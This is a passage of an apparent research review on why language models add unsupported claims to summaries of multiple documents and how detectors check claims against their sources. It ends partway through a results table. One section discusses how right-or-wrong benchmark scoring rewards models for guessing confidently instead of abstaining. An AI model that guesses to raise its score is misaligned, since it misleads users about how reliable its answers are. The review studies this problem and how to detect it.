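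Software that groups similar claims before writing a summary can also merge facts that should stay apart. For example, it can treat two different death tolls for the same event as one claim because the sentences differ only in the number. Guan grouped claims by how similar their sentences were, then used a second model to check that each claim in a proposed match followed from the other. Without that check, the share of correct matches fell from 90% to 71%.

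## Why do models fill gaps instead of leaving them out?

A model that loses track of a fact could omit it or write that the documents don't cover the subject. It often fills the gap instead, partly because most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining. A large set of documents also contains more passages that look like an answer but aren't one, and the model has learned from training what such documents usually say. Requests for general themes or long summaries also make it harder to leave things out. Researchers have directly tested the effects of misleading passages and prior knowledge, but the argument that test scoring encourages models to fill gaps is mostly theoretical, and nobody seems to have tested requests for themes.

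### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam in which a blank answer earns nothing. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − c(1 − p)

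When wrong answers carry no penalty (c = 0), the expected score from guessing is p, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. Otherwise, guessing raises the expected score only if p is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. With a 60% chance of being right, a model that answers gains 0.2 points on average under the first penalty and loses 0.6 under the second.

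Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the team reviewed mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose data and training methods, which could pass the incentive to guess on to the models. The link is indirect, and OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

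Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument in a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions, first normally and then with a check in which each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Score at c = 1 without check | Score at c = 1 with check |
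|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when each wrong answer lost a point. For GPT-5, the figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of the total to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that removed two thirds of the errors. The experiment doesn't show that developers have made such choices, or that those choices explain how current models behave.

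Incentives don't fully explain the behavior either. In another run, the team stated the scoring rules in each question. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. When the rules were equivalent to a penalty of 3 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than never answering. They evidently overestimated how likely they were to be right.

The argument also applies to models that read documents, because a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues also note that such tests give no credit for leaving out dubious details. For summaries, a similar incentive would arise whenever graders reward coverage without deducting for unsupported claims. People who rate answers during training may strengthen the incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that they often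 prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models learn to match this preference.

### How much the habit varies

Some current models guess far more than others. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, measures the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, although the test does not cover summaries. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, at 4%. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026.

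Guessing doesn't simply reflect a lack of knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly. For LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, that share was only 8%.

A model can also have a high rate but make few errors overall. When Fable 5.2 gave a full answer, it was right about 87% of the time. The net score deducts one point for each error, so answering makes sense whenever a model is more than 50% sure, though some of those answers will be wrong. The rate doesn't show whether a wrong answer was a guess or a confident false belief.

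The test gives models no documents, so we can't use these figures to predict how often a model will add unsupported claims to a summary. A model might guess freely from memory but keep to a text when it has one. Some leading models almost never invented details about people or clauses that were missing from the documents they were given, even with very long inputs.

### Why absence is hard to establish

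A model needs to find only one passage to report that a hospital has a broken scanner, but it must rule out every passage in every report to say that no hospital mentions medicine supplies. Each additional report could contain a passage that resembles an answer, such as a note that a spare part for the scanner at D arrived late. If each report had an independent 5% chance of containing a passage the model mistakes for an answer, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 10% with two reports and 40% with ten.

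*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested one kind of false match, a passage on the right subject that is less specific than the question. In one example, a model had to name the disease a drug treats. The correct answer was familial hyperlipidemia, but the page mentioned only hyperlipidemia, the broader category. The model could choose one of five specific diseases or "Not enough information to tell".

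Qwen2.5 7B declined to answer 83.8% of the questions when the page named neither the disease nor its family, but only 55.3% when the page named the family. Its share of wrong answers rose from 2.5% to 18.1%. Two other models of similar size and the larger Qwen2.5 14B showed the same pattern. An instruction to decline when the page named only a broad category did not solve the problem.

These groups contained different questions, so the team also edited the pages for 130 questions whose answers were in the original text. In one version they replaced the disease's name with the name of its family, and in the other they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The models declined to answer 17.4 points less often when they saw the family name. This is good evidence that a near match causes some of the guessing, because the questions and options stayed the same.

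But the multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the effect, because it offers five specific diseases, whereas a summary can just say "hyperlipidemia". When Rayeed and colleagues removed the options from a sample of questions, no model gave the exact disease after reading a page that named only the family. Each question also came with a single page, so the experiment shows how a near match affects a model but not how often near matches occur in a larger set of pages.

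Tests on patient records come closer to that situation. For *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) turned the hospital records of 385 patients into dialogues covering several visits, then asked 1,500 questions about facts missing from the patient's record. The table shows how often each model correctly replied that it did not have enough information.

| Model | No record | Last visit only | Full record |
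|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36% | 88% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 90% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 93% | 75% |

All four models abstained less often with the full record than with the last visit alone. False matches may not explain the whole difference, because the models could also have become more likely to answer questions of every kind. With only the last visit, they correctly answered 12% to 16% of questions about laboratory results, presumably because most of the results came from earlier visits. With the full record, they correctly answered 78% to 84%. A model that can answer most ordinary questions may also try to answer the impossible ones.

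Giving a model less text isn't always safer. Every model abstained less often with no record than with the full record, though GPT-4o mini differed by only one point.

*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) also found that full patient histories made it harder for models to abstain. Averaged over four models, accuracy on unanswerable questions was 14.8% with the full history and 33.5% with passages that software selected as close in meaning to the question. The selected text was both shorter and more relevant, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of relevance. The results of both studies are consistent with the finding by Belem and colleagues that models abstained less often as document sets grew.

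### Knowledge from training

What a model learned in training can fill a gap in the sources or override what they state. When a model added a title and first name to "Mr Juncker", it filled a gap, since nothing in the article contradicted them.

Such additions are least reliable for obscure details. Kalai and colleagues analyzed facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They proved that, under idealized conditions, a model trained only to predict text should have an error rate on these facts at least roughly equal to the share that appears exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The medicine supplies at one hospital are similarly obscure, so a model that fills this gap is likely to write what is typical of hospitals in general.

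Documents do reduce reliance on memory. In the experiment by Rayeed and colleagues, the three mid-sized models declined to answer 28.5 points more often after reading a page without the answer than when they had no page. The increase was about half as large when the page named the disease's family. The models were therefore more likely to answer from memory, or guess, after reading related text than after reading text that plainly didn't help.

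The evidence is more divided on whether models override documents with their own knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that all the models it tested did worse when the required answer contradicted what they had learned, except in tasks that needed no knowledge. In *FaithfulRAG* (2025), performance fell by 9.7% to 29.9% when the documents conflicted with the model's knowledge. In one type of error, the model ignored the text and gave the answer it remembered. But *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites findings that large models follow coherent documents even when the documents contradict what they have learned, especially when their own knowledge is weak.

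The quality of the conflicting text may explain the difference. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) distinguishes passages in which researchers swapped one name for another, which often read implausibly, from fluent passages written to support the new fact. In one earlier study, models followed the fluent passages 96% of the time. The paper also describes two ways a transformer can lose information from its input. The attention heads that copy the information can fail to retain it, and the feed-forward modules, another part of each layer, can then overwrite it with knowledge from training.

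Real inspection reports are usually coherent, so a model would probably override them less often than it would fill their gaps. If a report clearly states that hospital B has enough nurses, the model can follow it, but if the report doesn't mention nurses, the model has only the patterns it learned in training to go on.

### Requests for themes and takeaways

A user who asks for "key themes" or "takeaways" wants claims that go beyond any one document. For the five hospitals, "Staffing was a problem at three sites" is grounded. "Hospitals struggle with staffing and equipment" sounds more like a theme, but it turns one broken scanner into a general problem. Asking for a fixed number of takeaways adds pressure to include unsupported claims. If the user asks for five and the reports support only three, the model has to split a point, pad the list, add something unsupported or give fewer than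 five.

When a model is asked about medicine supplies and the reports don't mention them, it can correctly answer that the reports don't cover the topic. That answer is almost never correct when the model is asked for themes, because any set of documents has some theme. The model must instead decide how broad each claim can be, and few prompts set a limit.

This explanation is plausible, but no published experiment seems to compare requests for themes with requests for specific facts on the same documents. The nearest evidence is from Belem and colleagues, who found that models asked for shared insights often presented a point from one document as shared. The wording of the request can't be the only cause of overgeneralization, because some models tested by Peters and Chin-Yee broadened medical findings even when asked to avoid inaccuracies.

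### The last part of a long summary

A request for a long summary could also make a model write more than it can support. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang and colleagues gave four models single documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and asked for either a short summary of 100 to 200 words or a long one whose length grew with the input. For an 8,000-token document, they asked for a long summary of 1,600 to 2,000 words.

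Longer input did not make the long summaries less faithful overall. For Llama 3.1 8B, an LLM judge found 79% to 87% of the content faithful, with no clear trend as input grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

A claim's position within the summary mattered more. The team split each summary into atomic claims and used a second model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported each one. It then averaged the scores over five equal parts of the summary. For Llama's long summaries of 8,000-token documents, the average fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. An appendix attributes those figures to GPT-4o mini and gives 0.74 and 0.67 for Llama, so Llama's average fell in either case, but by an uncertain amount. These scores can't be compared directly with the overall percentages, which come from a different measure.

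Part of the decline may come from the scoring, which compared each claim with one piece of the source at a time. Like the method of Wan and colleagues, it can penalize a closing sentence that correctly combines several passages.

The team concludes that the drop is larger in long summaries, but its detailed results support this only weakly. Averaged over all input lengths, the last part of Llama's long summaries scored about 8 points below the rest on a 100-point scale, compared with 7 points for its short summaries. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gaps were 7 points in long summaries and 5 in short ones. For GPT-4o mini, the gap was smaller in long summaries, at 8 points compared with 10 in short ones.

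Mistral 7B was the exception. Its long summaries stayed about equally faithful throughout, and in several cases the last part scored higher than the average of the first four. However, its short summaries usually became less faithful towards the end.

Human writers did not show the same decline when the team compared their long summaries of news articles with Llama's summaries of articles from the same collection. The human scores dipped in the middle and recovered by the end, while Llama's fell below 0.6. The decline is therefore not inherent to summaries, although this comparison covers only one model and one collection.

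Models may fill gaps because of how they distribute attention. A model writing the end of a summary can attend to its own earlier sentences as well as to the source. In Llama, the final sentence had nearly four times as much attention weight as the first or middle sentence, while in Mistral the three were similar. The team reports that in most models other than Mistral, attention became more concentrated on the generated text as the summary grew. A model that relies on its own sentences can continue them fluently without going back to the source, and may build on an earlier mistake.

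These results are correlational, so they don't establish that the shift in attention causes the errors. Some shift is inevitable, because a longer summary gives the model more of its own text to attend to. Llama and Mistral also differ in training and many other ways that could affect both attention and faithfulness. The model may also have used the most important material by the end, so it both relies on its earlier sentences and writes less well-supported ones. To test the cause, researchers could hold the document and the unfinished summary fixed, force more attention back to the source, and check whether the next sentences become more faithful.

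## How are ungrounded claims detected?

Most detectors split a summary into claims, find relevant passages in the sources, and test whether those passages support each claim. Usually, a claim is accepted if any single passage supports it. This rule can catch invented claims, but it also rejects correct claims that only several documents together support, such as "three of the five reports describe nurse shortages". A detector can avoid that mistake by processing several documents together, or by checking each one and then counting. Some detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the summary instead of checking the sources, so they can miss unsupported claims that the model generated with high confidence.

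### Splitting the summary and restoring context

One part of a sentence can be right and another wrong, so detectors usually start by having a language model split each sentence into a list of atomic claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for this list. Each claim should contain only one checkable assertion, the list should cover the whole sentence, it should include everyone and everything named in the sentence, and no two claims should have nearly the same meaning.

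The model that splits summary sentences into claims doesn't need the source documents. *Averaging Bias* (2026) withheld them so that the model would list what each sentence asserts without judging whether it is correct. In one of the paper's datasets, the model split 4,903 summary sentences into 23,121 claims, or nearly five per sentence.

Splitting a summary too finely can lose a claim about how facts relate. If "the scanner broke, and as a result waiting times doubled" is split into a claim about the scanner and one about waiting times, a detector can mark both as supported even if no source document connects them. The instructions in *LOOMSUM* (2026), which covers summaries of documents with tables, keep such linked statements together, even across sentences. They also allow a comparison that needs several numbers to remain a single claim.

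It isn't clear that splitting makes verdicts more accurate. In *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the small detector of the same name, splitting raised GPT-4's average accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4. It also made checking two to four times as expensive. The clearer benefit of splitting is that it shows readers which part of a sentence failed.

Some claims can't be checked on their own. In "It has a broken scanner", "it" must first be replaced with the name of a hospital, a step called decontextualization. The test for this in *TriQua* (2026) also covers descriptions such as "the hospital", relative times such as "last month", and comparisons. The typical failure is a wrong replacement. If the model writes "Hospital B" where the summary referred to Hospital D, the detector rejects a correct claim. Of the several methods *TriQua* compares for splitting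 text into claims, VeriScore produced self-contained claims most often but was less faithful to the text it split.

Errors in splitting an answer into claims can be rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 were unclear on their own, and the model had missed three other claims. A summary of five similar hospital inspection reports is probably harder to split correctly, because "the hospital" could refer to any of the five hospitals.

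### Finding passages and testing entailment

A detector can check a claim against all the sources at once, against each chunk of the sources separately, or against only the passages most similar to the claim. Chunk sizes vary greatly. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) tested one detector that reads about 350 tokens at a time and a later version of MiniCheck that reads about 32,000.

Searching saves the most work, but it can miss evidence that doesn't resemble the claim. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a question about which government post was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One paragraph, about the film, identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, and a second, about Temple, gives the post. The question mentions the film but not Temple. Over 543 questions of this type, a similarity search ranked the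 first paragraph above an irrelevant one about 93% of the time, but the second, which contains the answer, only about 80% of the time.

A detector needs all five reports to confirm the claim that three of them describe nurse shortages. A search for nurse shortages will probably return the reports on A, B and C but not those on D and E, which don't mention nurse numbers.

Once it has a passage, the detector tests entailment by estimating how likely it is that the claim follows from the passage. Traditional entailment models classify whether the claim follows from the passage, contradicts it, or does neither. MiniCheck merges the last two into "unsupported". Guan keeps them separate to find sources that contradict each other, so that the summary can report the disagreement. Metropolitansky and Larson add an "inconclusive" verdict for ambiguous or conflicting sources.

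A common mistake is to accept a claim because most of it matches the source. To guard against this, the LLM judge prompt in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) requires support for every meaningful part of the claim and draws attention to negation, quantities, units and dates. Under that rule, a report that hospital A was short of nurses in March would not support a claim that it was short of nurses in April.

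The wording of a claim also affects detection. Kumar found that small entailment models relied mainly on topic when a statement was about the passage itself, such as "this text contains information about" a subject. These models had been trained on statements about the world. Such models may also misjudge a claim about what "three of the five reports" describe, since it too is a statement about texts.

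### Combining the scores

Each claim now has one score per passage, and the detector has to reduce them to a single number. Let E(d, c) be the probability that passage d entails claim c. With m passages, the usual score for the claim is the highest of these:

s(c) = max[E(d₁, c), E(d₂, c), …, E(dₘ, c)]

The score for a summary of n claims is the average:

S = [s(c₁) + s(c₂) + … + s(cₙ)] / n

*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* uses this method, although it averages the claim scores within each sentence. Taking the maximum makes sense for most claims because one supporting source is enough. In the following example, with made-up scores, only the report on D supports the claim that D has a broken scanner. That claim's five scores average 0.21 and the lowest is 0.01, so a detector using either the average or the minimum would reject a correct claim.

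| Claim (all scores made up) | Report A | Report B | Report C | Report D | Report E | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hospital D has a broken scanner." | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| "Three of the five reports describe nurse shortages." | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| "Hospital B has a broken scanner." | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| "Medicine supplies were disrupted." | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

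With a cutoff of 0.5, the detector correctly accepts the claim about the scanner at D and rejects the claims about the invented disruption and the scanner at B. But it wrongly rejects the accurate count of nurse shortages, because no single report entails it. The report on A establishes one shortage and doesn't cover the other hospitals. The summary scores 0.37, although two of its four claims are grounded.

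Lowering the cutoff wouldn't help, because any cutoff low enough to accept the correct count, which scores 0.12, would also accept the claim that places the broken scanner at the wrong hospital. That claim scores 0.31 because the report on D does describe a broken scanner.

Taking the highest support score across passages also makes a detector more lenient as documents are added, because each extra passage is another chance of a false match. If each irrelevant passage had an independent 1% chance of seeming to support an invented claim, the detector would wrongly accept the claim about 10% of the time with 10 passages and 63% of the time with 100.

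### Claims that need several documents

The simplest fix is to give the detector all five reports as one passage. It can then find the three shortages and check that D and E don't add a fourth. If the count scored 0.90 (another made-up figure) this way, the detector would accept it and the summary's score would rise to 0.56.

In Kumar's experiments, a small entailment model received correct statements that needed two paragraphs to confirm. It gave them an average probability of 10% with one of the paragraphs and 56% with both. In a separate test on 200 questions, the average was 13% when a necessary paragraph was paired with an irrelevant one, compared with 54% for the correct pair. The pair with the irrelevant paragraph was longer, so the extra text doesn't explain the gain. The experiments used questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, not summaries, but a count across reports also needs more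 than one passage to confirm.

A detector can easily process five short reports together, but not hundreds of long ones. It also can't check a claim against every combination of documents, since 100 documents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. It therefore has to select evidence first, and it can leave out a document needed to check the claim.

Another fix is to break the claim into questions that each need only one document. For the nurse shortages, the detector checks whether each report describes one. Three answers are yes and two are no, and ordinary software can count them. *SAFE* (2026), a method for checking reasoning that draws on several passages, similarly separates two kinds of step. One takes a single fact from a single passage and must cite it. The other performs one comparison, calculation or inference on facts already established and may not look up anything new.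 Separating the steps lets a reader see whether an error came from misreading a report or from miscounting.

This works only if the questions are good. On the MuSiQue dataset, when Kumar's model judged paragraphs by the whole question, it ranked the paragraph needed for a later step above an irrelevant one about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure was 84% when the model used questions that the dataset's creators had divided into steps, but only 64% when a language model divided them with the help of the top search result.

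Guan's system groups equivalent claims from different documents, so that one statement can cite all of its sources. On 450 facts that had support in at least two news articles, grouping raised the share of supporting passages found from 38% to 64%. It helps when several articles report the same event. It wouldn't merge "hospital A lacks nurses" with "hospital B lacks nurses", because neither claim entails the other.

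Many detectors don't try to combine evidence from several documents. The MiniCheck paper states that its method assumes a single document is enough to confirm each supported claim. The paper notes that a user could join several documents into one input, but none of its test datasets required this. A good score on those datasets therefore shows little about how well a detector checks claims that combine documents.

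### Reporting the evidence or its absence

If a detector only labels a claim "unsupported", the reader has to search all the documents to check it. A more useful detector shows the passage behind each accepted claim and marks the exact unsupported words in each rejected one. Huang and Lane test how well detectors mark these words, and note that even in human annotations it can be unclear where an unsupported phrase begins and ends.

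LLM judges can produce quotations that aren't in the source, so a detector needs a way to check that its evidence exists. The judge in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* must copy an exact quote for each supported claim and leave the quote field empty for other claims. Software can then search the source for the quote. Metropolitansky and Larson avoid quotations by numbering the source sentences. The model returns the numbers of the sentences it selects and a summary of them, and the software discards any numbers that don't exist.

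Neither safeguard shows that the evidence supports the claim. Guan distinguishes whether a quote is genuine from whether it supports the claim, and lists ways the evidence can fail even when the quote is genuine. For example, the model may have misread the passage, or the software may have found the same words elsewhere in the document. A short, genuine quote still saves work, and Guan reports that readers checked each claim 3.4 times faster with his system.

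A detector cannot quote a passage to show that a fact is missing. It can only report, for example, that it searched all five documents for medicine supplies and found nothing, and that report is only as reliable as the search.

### Small trained checkers and LLM judges

*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, LLM-AggreFact's public ranking of detectors, describes two ways to check whether documents support a claim. Developers can train a small model specifically for this task or prompt a general language model. Both methods need only the finished summary and its sources, so they work regardless of which model wrote the summary.

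Training a checker takes many examples of claims that look supported but aren't. The MiniCheck team used GPT-4 to generate them. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination, then a document that included both. It then wrote another document without one of the two sentences, and the team kept this document as an unsupported example if it no longer supported the claim. A model trained on such pairs has to check for missing details and can't rely on general similarity between the claim and the document.

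The team also created training examples starting from real documents. They had GPT-4 summarize parts of each document, then deleted one sentence of the source at a time and recorded which claims in the summary still had support. The best of the resulting models had 770 million parameters and was about as accurate as GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with this model and $107 with GPT-4.

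MiniCheck is trained to combine sentences within one document, but not facts from several documents. It also gives a score without a reason. *ThinknCheck* (2026) addresses this by training a compact model to write a short chain of reasoning before answering yes or no, although the reasoning can be wrong too. Trained checkers can do badly on kinds of text they weren't trained on, and Huang and Lane found that prompted reasoning models were more consistent across tasks.

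An LLM judge needs no special training and can read all the sources together if they fit in its context window, so it is a natural choice for claims that combine documents. However, it can require a lot of computation. With 100,000 tokens of sources and 50 claims, checking each claim separately means processing 5 million tokens. Putting all the claims in one prompt avoids reprocessing the sources, but the judge then has to handle more claims at once.

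The judge also has the weaknesses of any model that reads long input. Wan and colleagues found that reordering the documents changed the accuracy of a judge based on GPT-4o. They recommend checking each document separately and taking the highest score, which was almost as accurate on average and doesn't depend on the order. But this method rejects the correct count of nurse shortages. It makes sense to check ordinary facts one document at a time and to read the documents together only for counts, comparisons and generalizations.

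### Questions and citations

Some detectors turn the summary into questions. From the claim "Hospital B has a broken scanner", a model might generate the question "Which hospital has a broken scanner?" A second model answers it once from the summary and once from the sources, and software compares the answers. Here the summary would give B and the sources would give D, so the check would catch the error and supply the correction. *LongNovel* (2026) lists this among the established methods for short texts.

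The method needs one model that writes good questions and another that answers them reliably. A question can easily miss the part of a claim that is wrong. For example, if the only question is what is broken at the hospital, both answers are "a scanner". Vague claims, such as "hospitals are under strain", are also hard to turn into useful questions.

A citation check compares each claim only with the documents the summary cites for it. This requires far less reading than checking every document, but it works only if the summary has citations, and it tests the citations as well as the claim. A correct claim that "three of the five reports describe nurse shortages" fails the check if it cites only one report.

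Guan runs two tests on each sentence. The first checks whether the cited passages together support the whole sentence. The second splits the sentence into atomic facts and checks each one separately, to catch an unsupported clause that the first test might miss. If a sentence fails either test, the system looks for a better citation or rewrites the sentence. It deletes any sentence that still fails after a set number of attempts.

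### Signals from the model that wrote the summary

Other detectors estimate how uncertain the model was when it wrote the summary. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these by the access to the model they need. Some need only text, such as several answers to the same request. Others use the probabilities the model gave to its words, and a third group uses the model's internal signals, including attention.

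Semantic entropy, one of the better-known measures, comes from repeated sampling. Software asks the model for several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and estimates the probability pₖ of each group. The entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ)

If all the answers agree, there is one group with probability 1 and the entropy is zero. If they split evenly between "supplies were disrupted" and "supplies were adequate", the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, and the detector flags the claim as doubtful.

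However, a claim that appears in every summary may still be unsupported. A model that has learned to associate hospital inspections with supply problems may add a disruption to the medicine supply to all ten of its summaries, even though none of the reports mentions medicine. The entropy would then be zero. Sampling shows how strongly the model tends to make a claim, but that tendency can come from its training as easily as from the documents. Summaries can also disagree about a supported claim, because one good summary may include the broken scanner while another leaves it out.

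Attention measurements have a similar limitation. A detector can measure how much of the model's attention went to the source documents and how much to the text it had already written. Low attention to the sources is a reasonable warning sign, but a model that wrongly attributes D's scanner to B may have attended closely to the report on D and attached the wrong name.

Researchers also train detectors on a model's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) train a detector on the hidden states of nine consecutive layers and test it on short answers to questions. They point out that a detector like this can score well by learning which questions are difficult, without telling right answers from wrong ones. The equivalent in a summary would be flagging every claim about medicine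 supplies, whether or not the reports support it.

Methods based on a model's internal signals also require access that many users don't have. Metropolitansky and Larson note that these methods often can't be used with closed models and may not work on claims extracted from a finished text. The methods can help developers decide which claims to check first, but only a comparison with the sources can show whether a claim is supported.

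### Tracing a claim through intermediate summaries

Many systems summarize documents in stages, so a claim in the final summary may come from a summary of summaries. Comparing the claim with the original documents can show that it is ungrounded but not where the error began. One process that Metropolitansky and Larson studied produced more than 100,000 intermediate texts, far too many to compare with every claim.

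Their method, VeriTrail, records which texts went into each summary and follows those links backwards. Suppose that a system summarizes the reports on A, B and C in one text and those on D and E in another, then combines the two. The final summary places the broken scanner at hospital B. VeriTrail proceeds as follows:

1. It compares the claim with the two intermediate summaries. The summary of D and E contains the same mistake, so the claim counts as fully supported for now.
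2. It follows that summary back to its inputs, the reports on D and E. Neither places a scanner at B, so the claim is no longer supported.
3. The claim had support in the intermediate summary but not in the reports behind it, so VeriTrail locates the error in the intermediate summary.

If VeriTrail finds no support for the claim at one stage, it can continue to earlier texts in case it missed evidence. The user sets how many failures in a row end the search. Stopping after the first failure takes less computation but rejects more correct claims. After a success, VeriTrail checks only the inputs of the texts that contained evidence. After a failure, it checks the inputs of every text it has just examined, to avoid repeating an oversight.

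Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in research agents in a similar way, but stopped at the first mistake. VeriTrail can continue past that point and combine evidence from different branches. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that a company "acquired two startups" as part of its expansion into healthcare. Two texts each mention one acquisition and a third describes the strategy, so the claim is supported only when all three are combined.

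### The strongest detectors of 2026

As of November 15, 2026, decision models held the top five published places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. These models answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text, and they include Nimble from Bespoke Labs, Clef from Cloudflare and Decider from Perplexity. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) combined two commercial decision models with a general language model from a third provider. The combined system was level with the best single decision model, at 79.5% balanced accuracy, which is the average of a system's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims.

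GauntletScore splits a claim into parts and asks the models a fixed question about each. It starts from even odds that the claim has support and multiplies them by a factor for each answer. For example, if two answers each favored support by 4 to 1, the odds would become 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. The system limits how far any one answer can move the odds, and it counts answers with the same origin only once.

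The two decision models check every claim. The general model, which is slower and more expensive, also checks a claim unless both decision models are confident that it has support. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree on it. On a sample of the test claims, the combined system therefore wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than the general model alone, but it also caught fewer unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company Genstrata developed the system, argue that false alarms waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker. That priority is reasonable when most claims are right, but less clearly so for a summary of medical records.

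GauntletScore can also weigh evidence from several sources, but Hobbs and Hinson switched this feature off for the benchmark, which supplies the text for each claim. The benchmark result therefore doesn't show whether GauntletScore would accept a claim that correctly counts something across five reports.

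## How reliable are the detectors when the sources are long?

Most detectors make many mistakes on long sources, and several get worse as the sources grow. In a 2026 test on novels, where guessing scores 50%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75.5% on passages of 16,000 tokens and 67.0% on passages of 100,000. The best model scored 83.0% at the longest setting, so the decline isn't universal. The human labels used to grade detectors are also often wrong. These errors make it harder to tell whether ungrounded claims become more common with longer input, because a detector whose error rates change with length can show a false trend.

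### Balanced accuracy

Suppose a set of summaries contains 90 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones. A detector that accepts every claim is right 90% of the time, although it catches none of the unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the average of 100% on the supported claims and 0% on the unsupported ones.

A second detector accepts 72 of the 90 supported claims (80%) and rejects 6 of the 10 unsupported ones (60%). It is right on only 78 of the 100 claims, but its balanced accuracy is 70%. Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake a detector makes more often, although this matters a great deal.

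### Eight datasets from 2024

Wan and colleagues tested detectors on eight datasets in which people had judged whether summaries were faithful. Average source length ranged from about 770 words in one dataset to 7,600 in another, which is still only around 10,000 tokens. A GPT-4o judge that read the full source averaged 64.1% balanced accuracy. MiniCheck scored each summary against each document separately, and averaged 63.3% using the highest of those scores, 58.1% using their mean and 56.5% using the lowest.

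Source length doesn't explain which datasets were hard. GPT-4o scored 76.7% on short stories of nearly 6,000 words but only 52.2% on MultiNews, where each set of articles averages under 800 words in total. Its two lowest scores were on MultiNews and DiverseSumm, the two collections that combine several news articles. Both include summaries by GPT-3.5, whose errors may be harder to spot than those of the older systems used in most of the other datasets.

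Changing the order of the documents moved GPT-4o's score by up to 7.8 points. The largest change was on MultiNews, where the score rose from 52.2% to 60.0% when the most relevant article came first. Some of that increase is probably chance, since the original order is random and the dataset has only 90 summaries.

### Novels of up to 100,000 tokens

*LongNovel*, published in August 2026, tests detectors on passages of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. The passages come from 29 Chinese novels and from BookSum, a collection of English literary chapters with human-written summaries. For the Chinese books, one annotator summarized each section of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens and two others corrected the summary. The team joined consecutive sections into longer passages, and Gemini 3 Pro condensed the matching summaries to 900 to 1,500 words.

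The test set has 600 summaries, half of them with hallucinations. The team obtained faulty summaries in two ways:

- **Natural errors.** GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o summarized the passages. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored each summary for consistency with the source, and Gemini 3 Flash read both verdicts and made the final decision.
- **Planted errors.** Three models rewrote human summaries to introduce errors of eight types, such as a wrong number, a reversed meaning or events in the wrong order.

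Two annotators then checked 204 of the 600 summaries against the source. Their agreement was 0.902, where 1 is perfect, but they saw each faulty summary next to a sound one, which made the task easier than judging a summary alone. The labels for the other 396 depend on the models' verdicts and on whether the condensing and rewriting worked as intended.

A detector scores each summary from 0 to 5, and a summary that scores 3 or more counts as free of hallucinations. The table shows the detectors' balanced accuracy.

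| Detector | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
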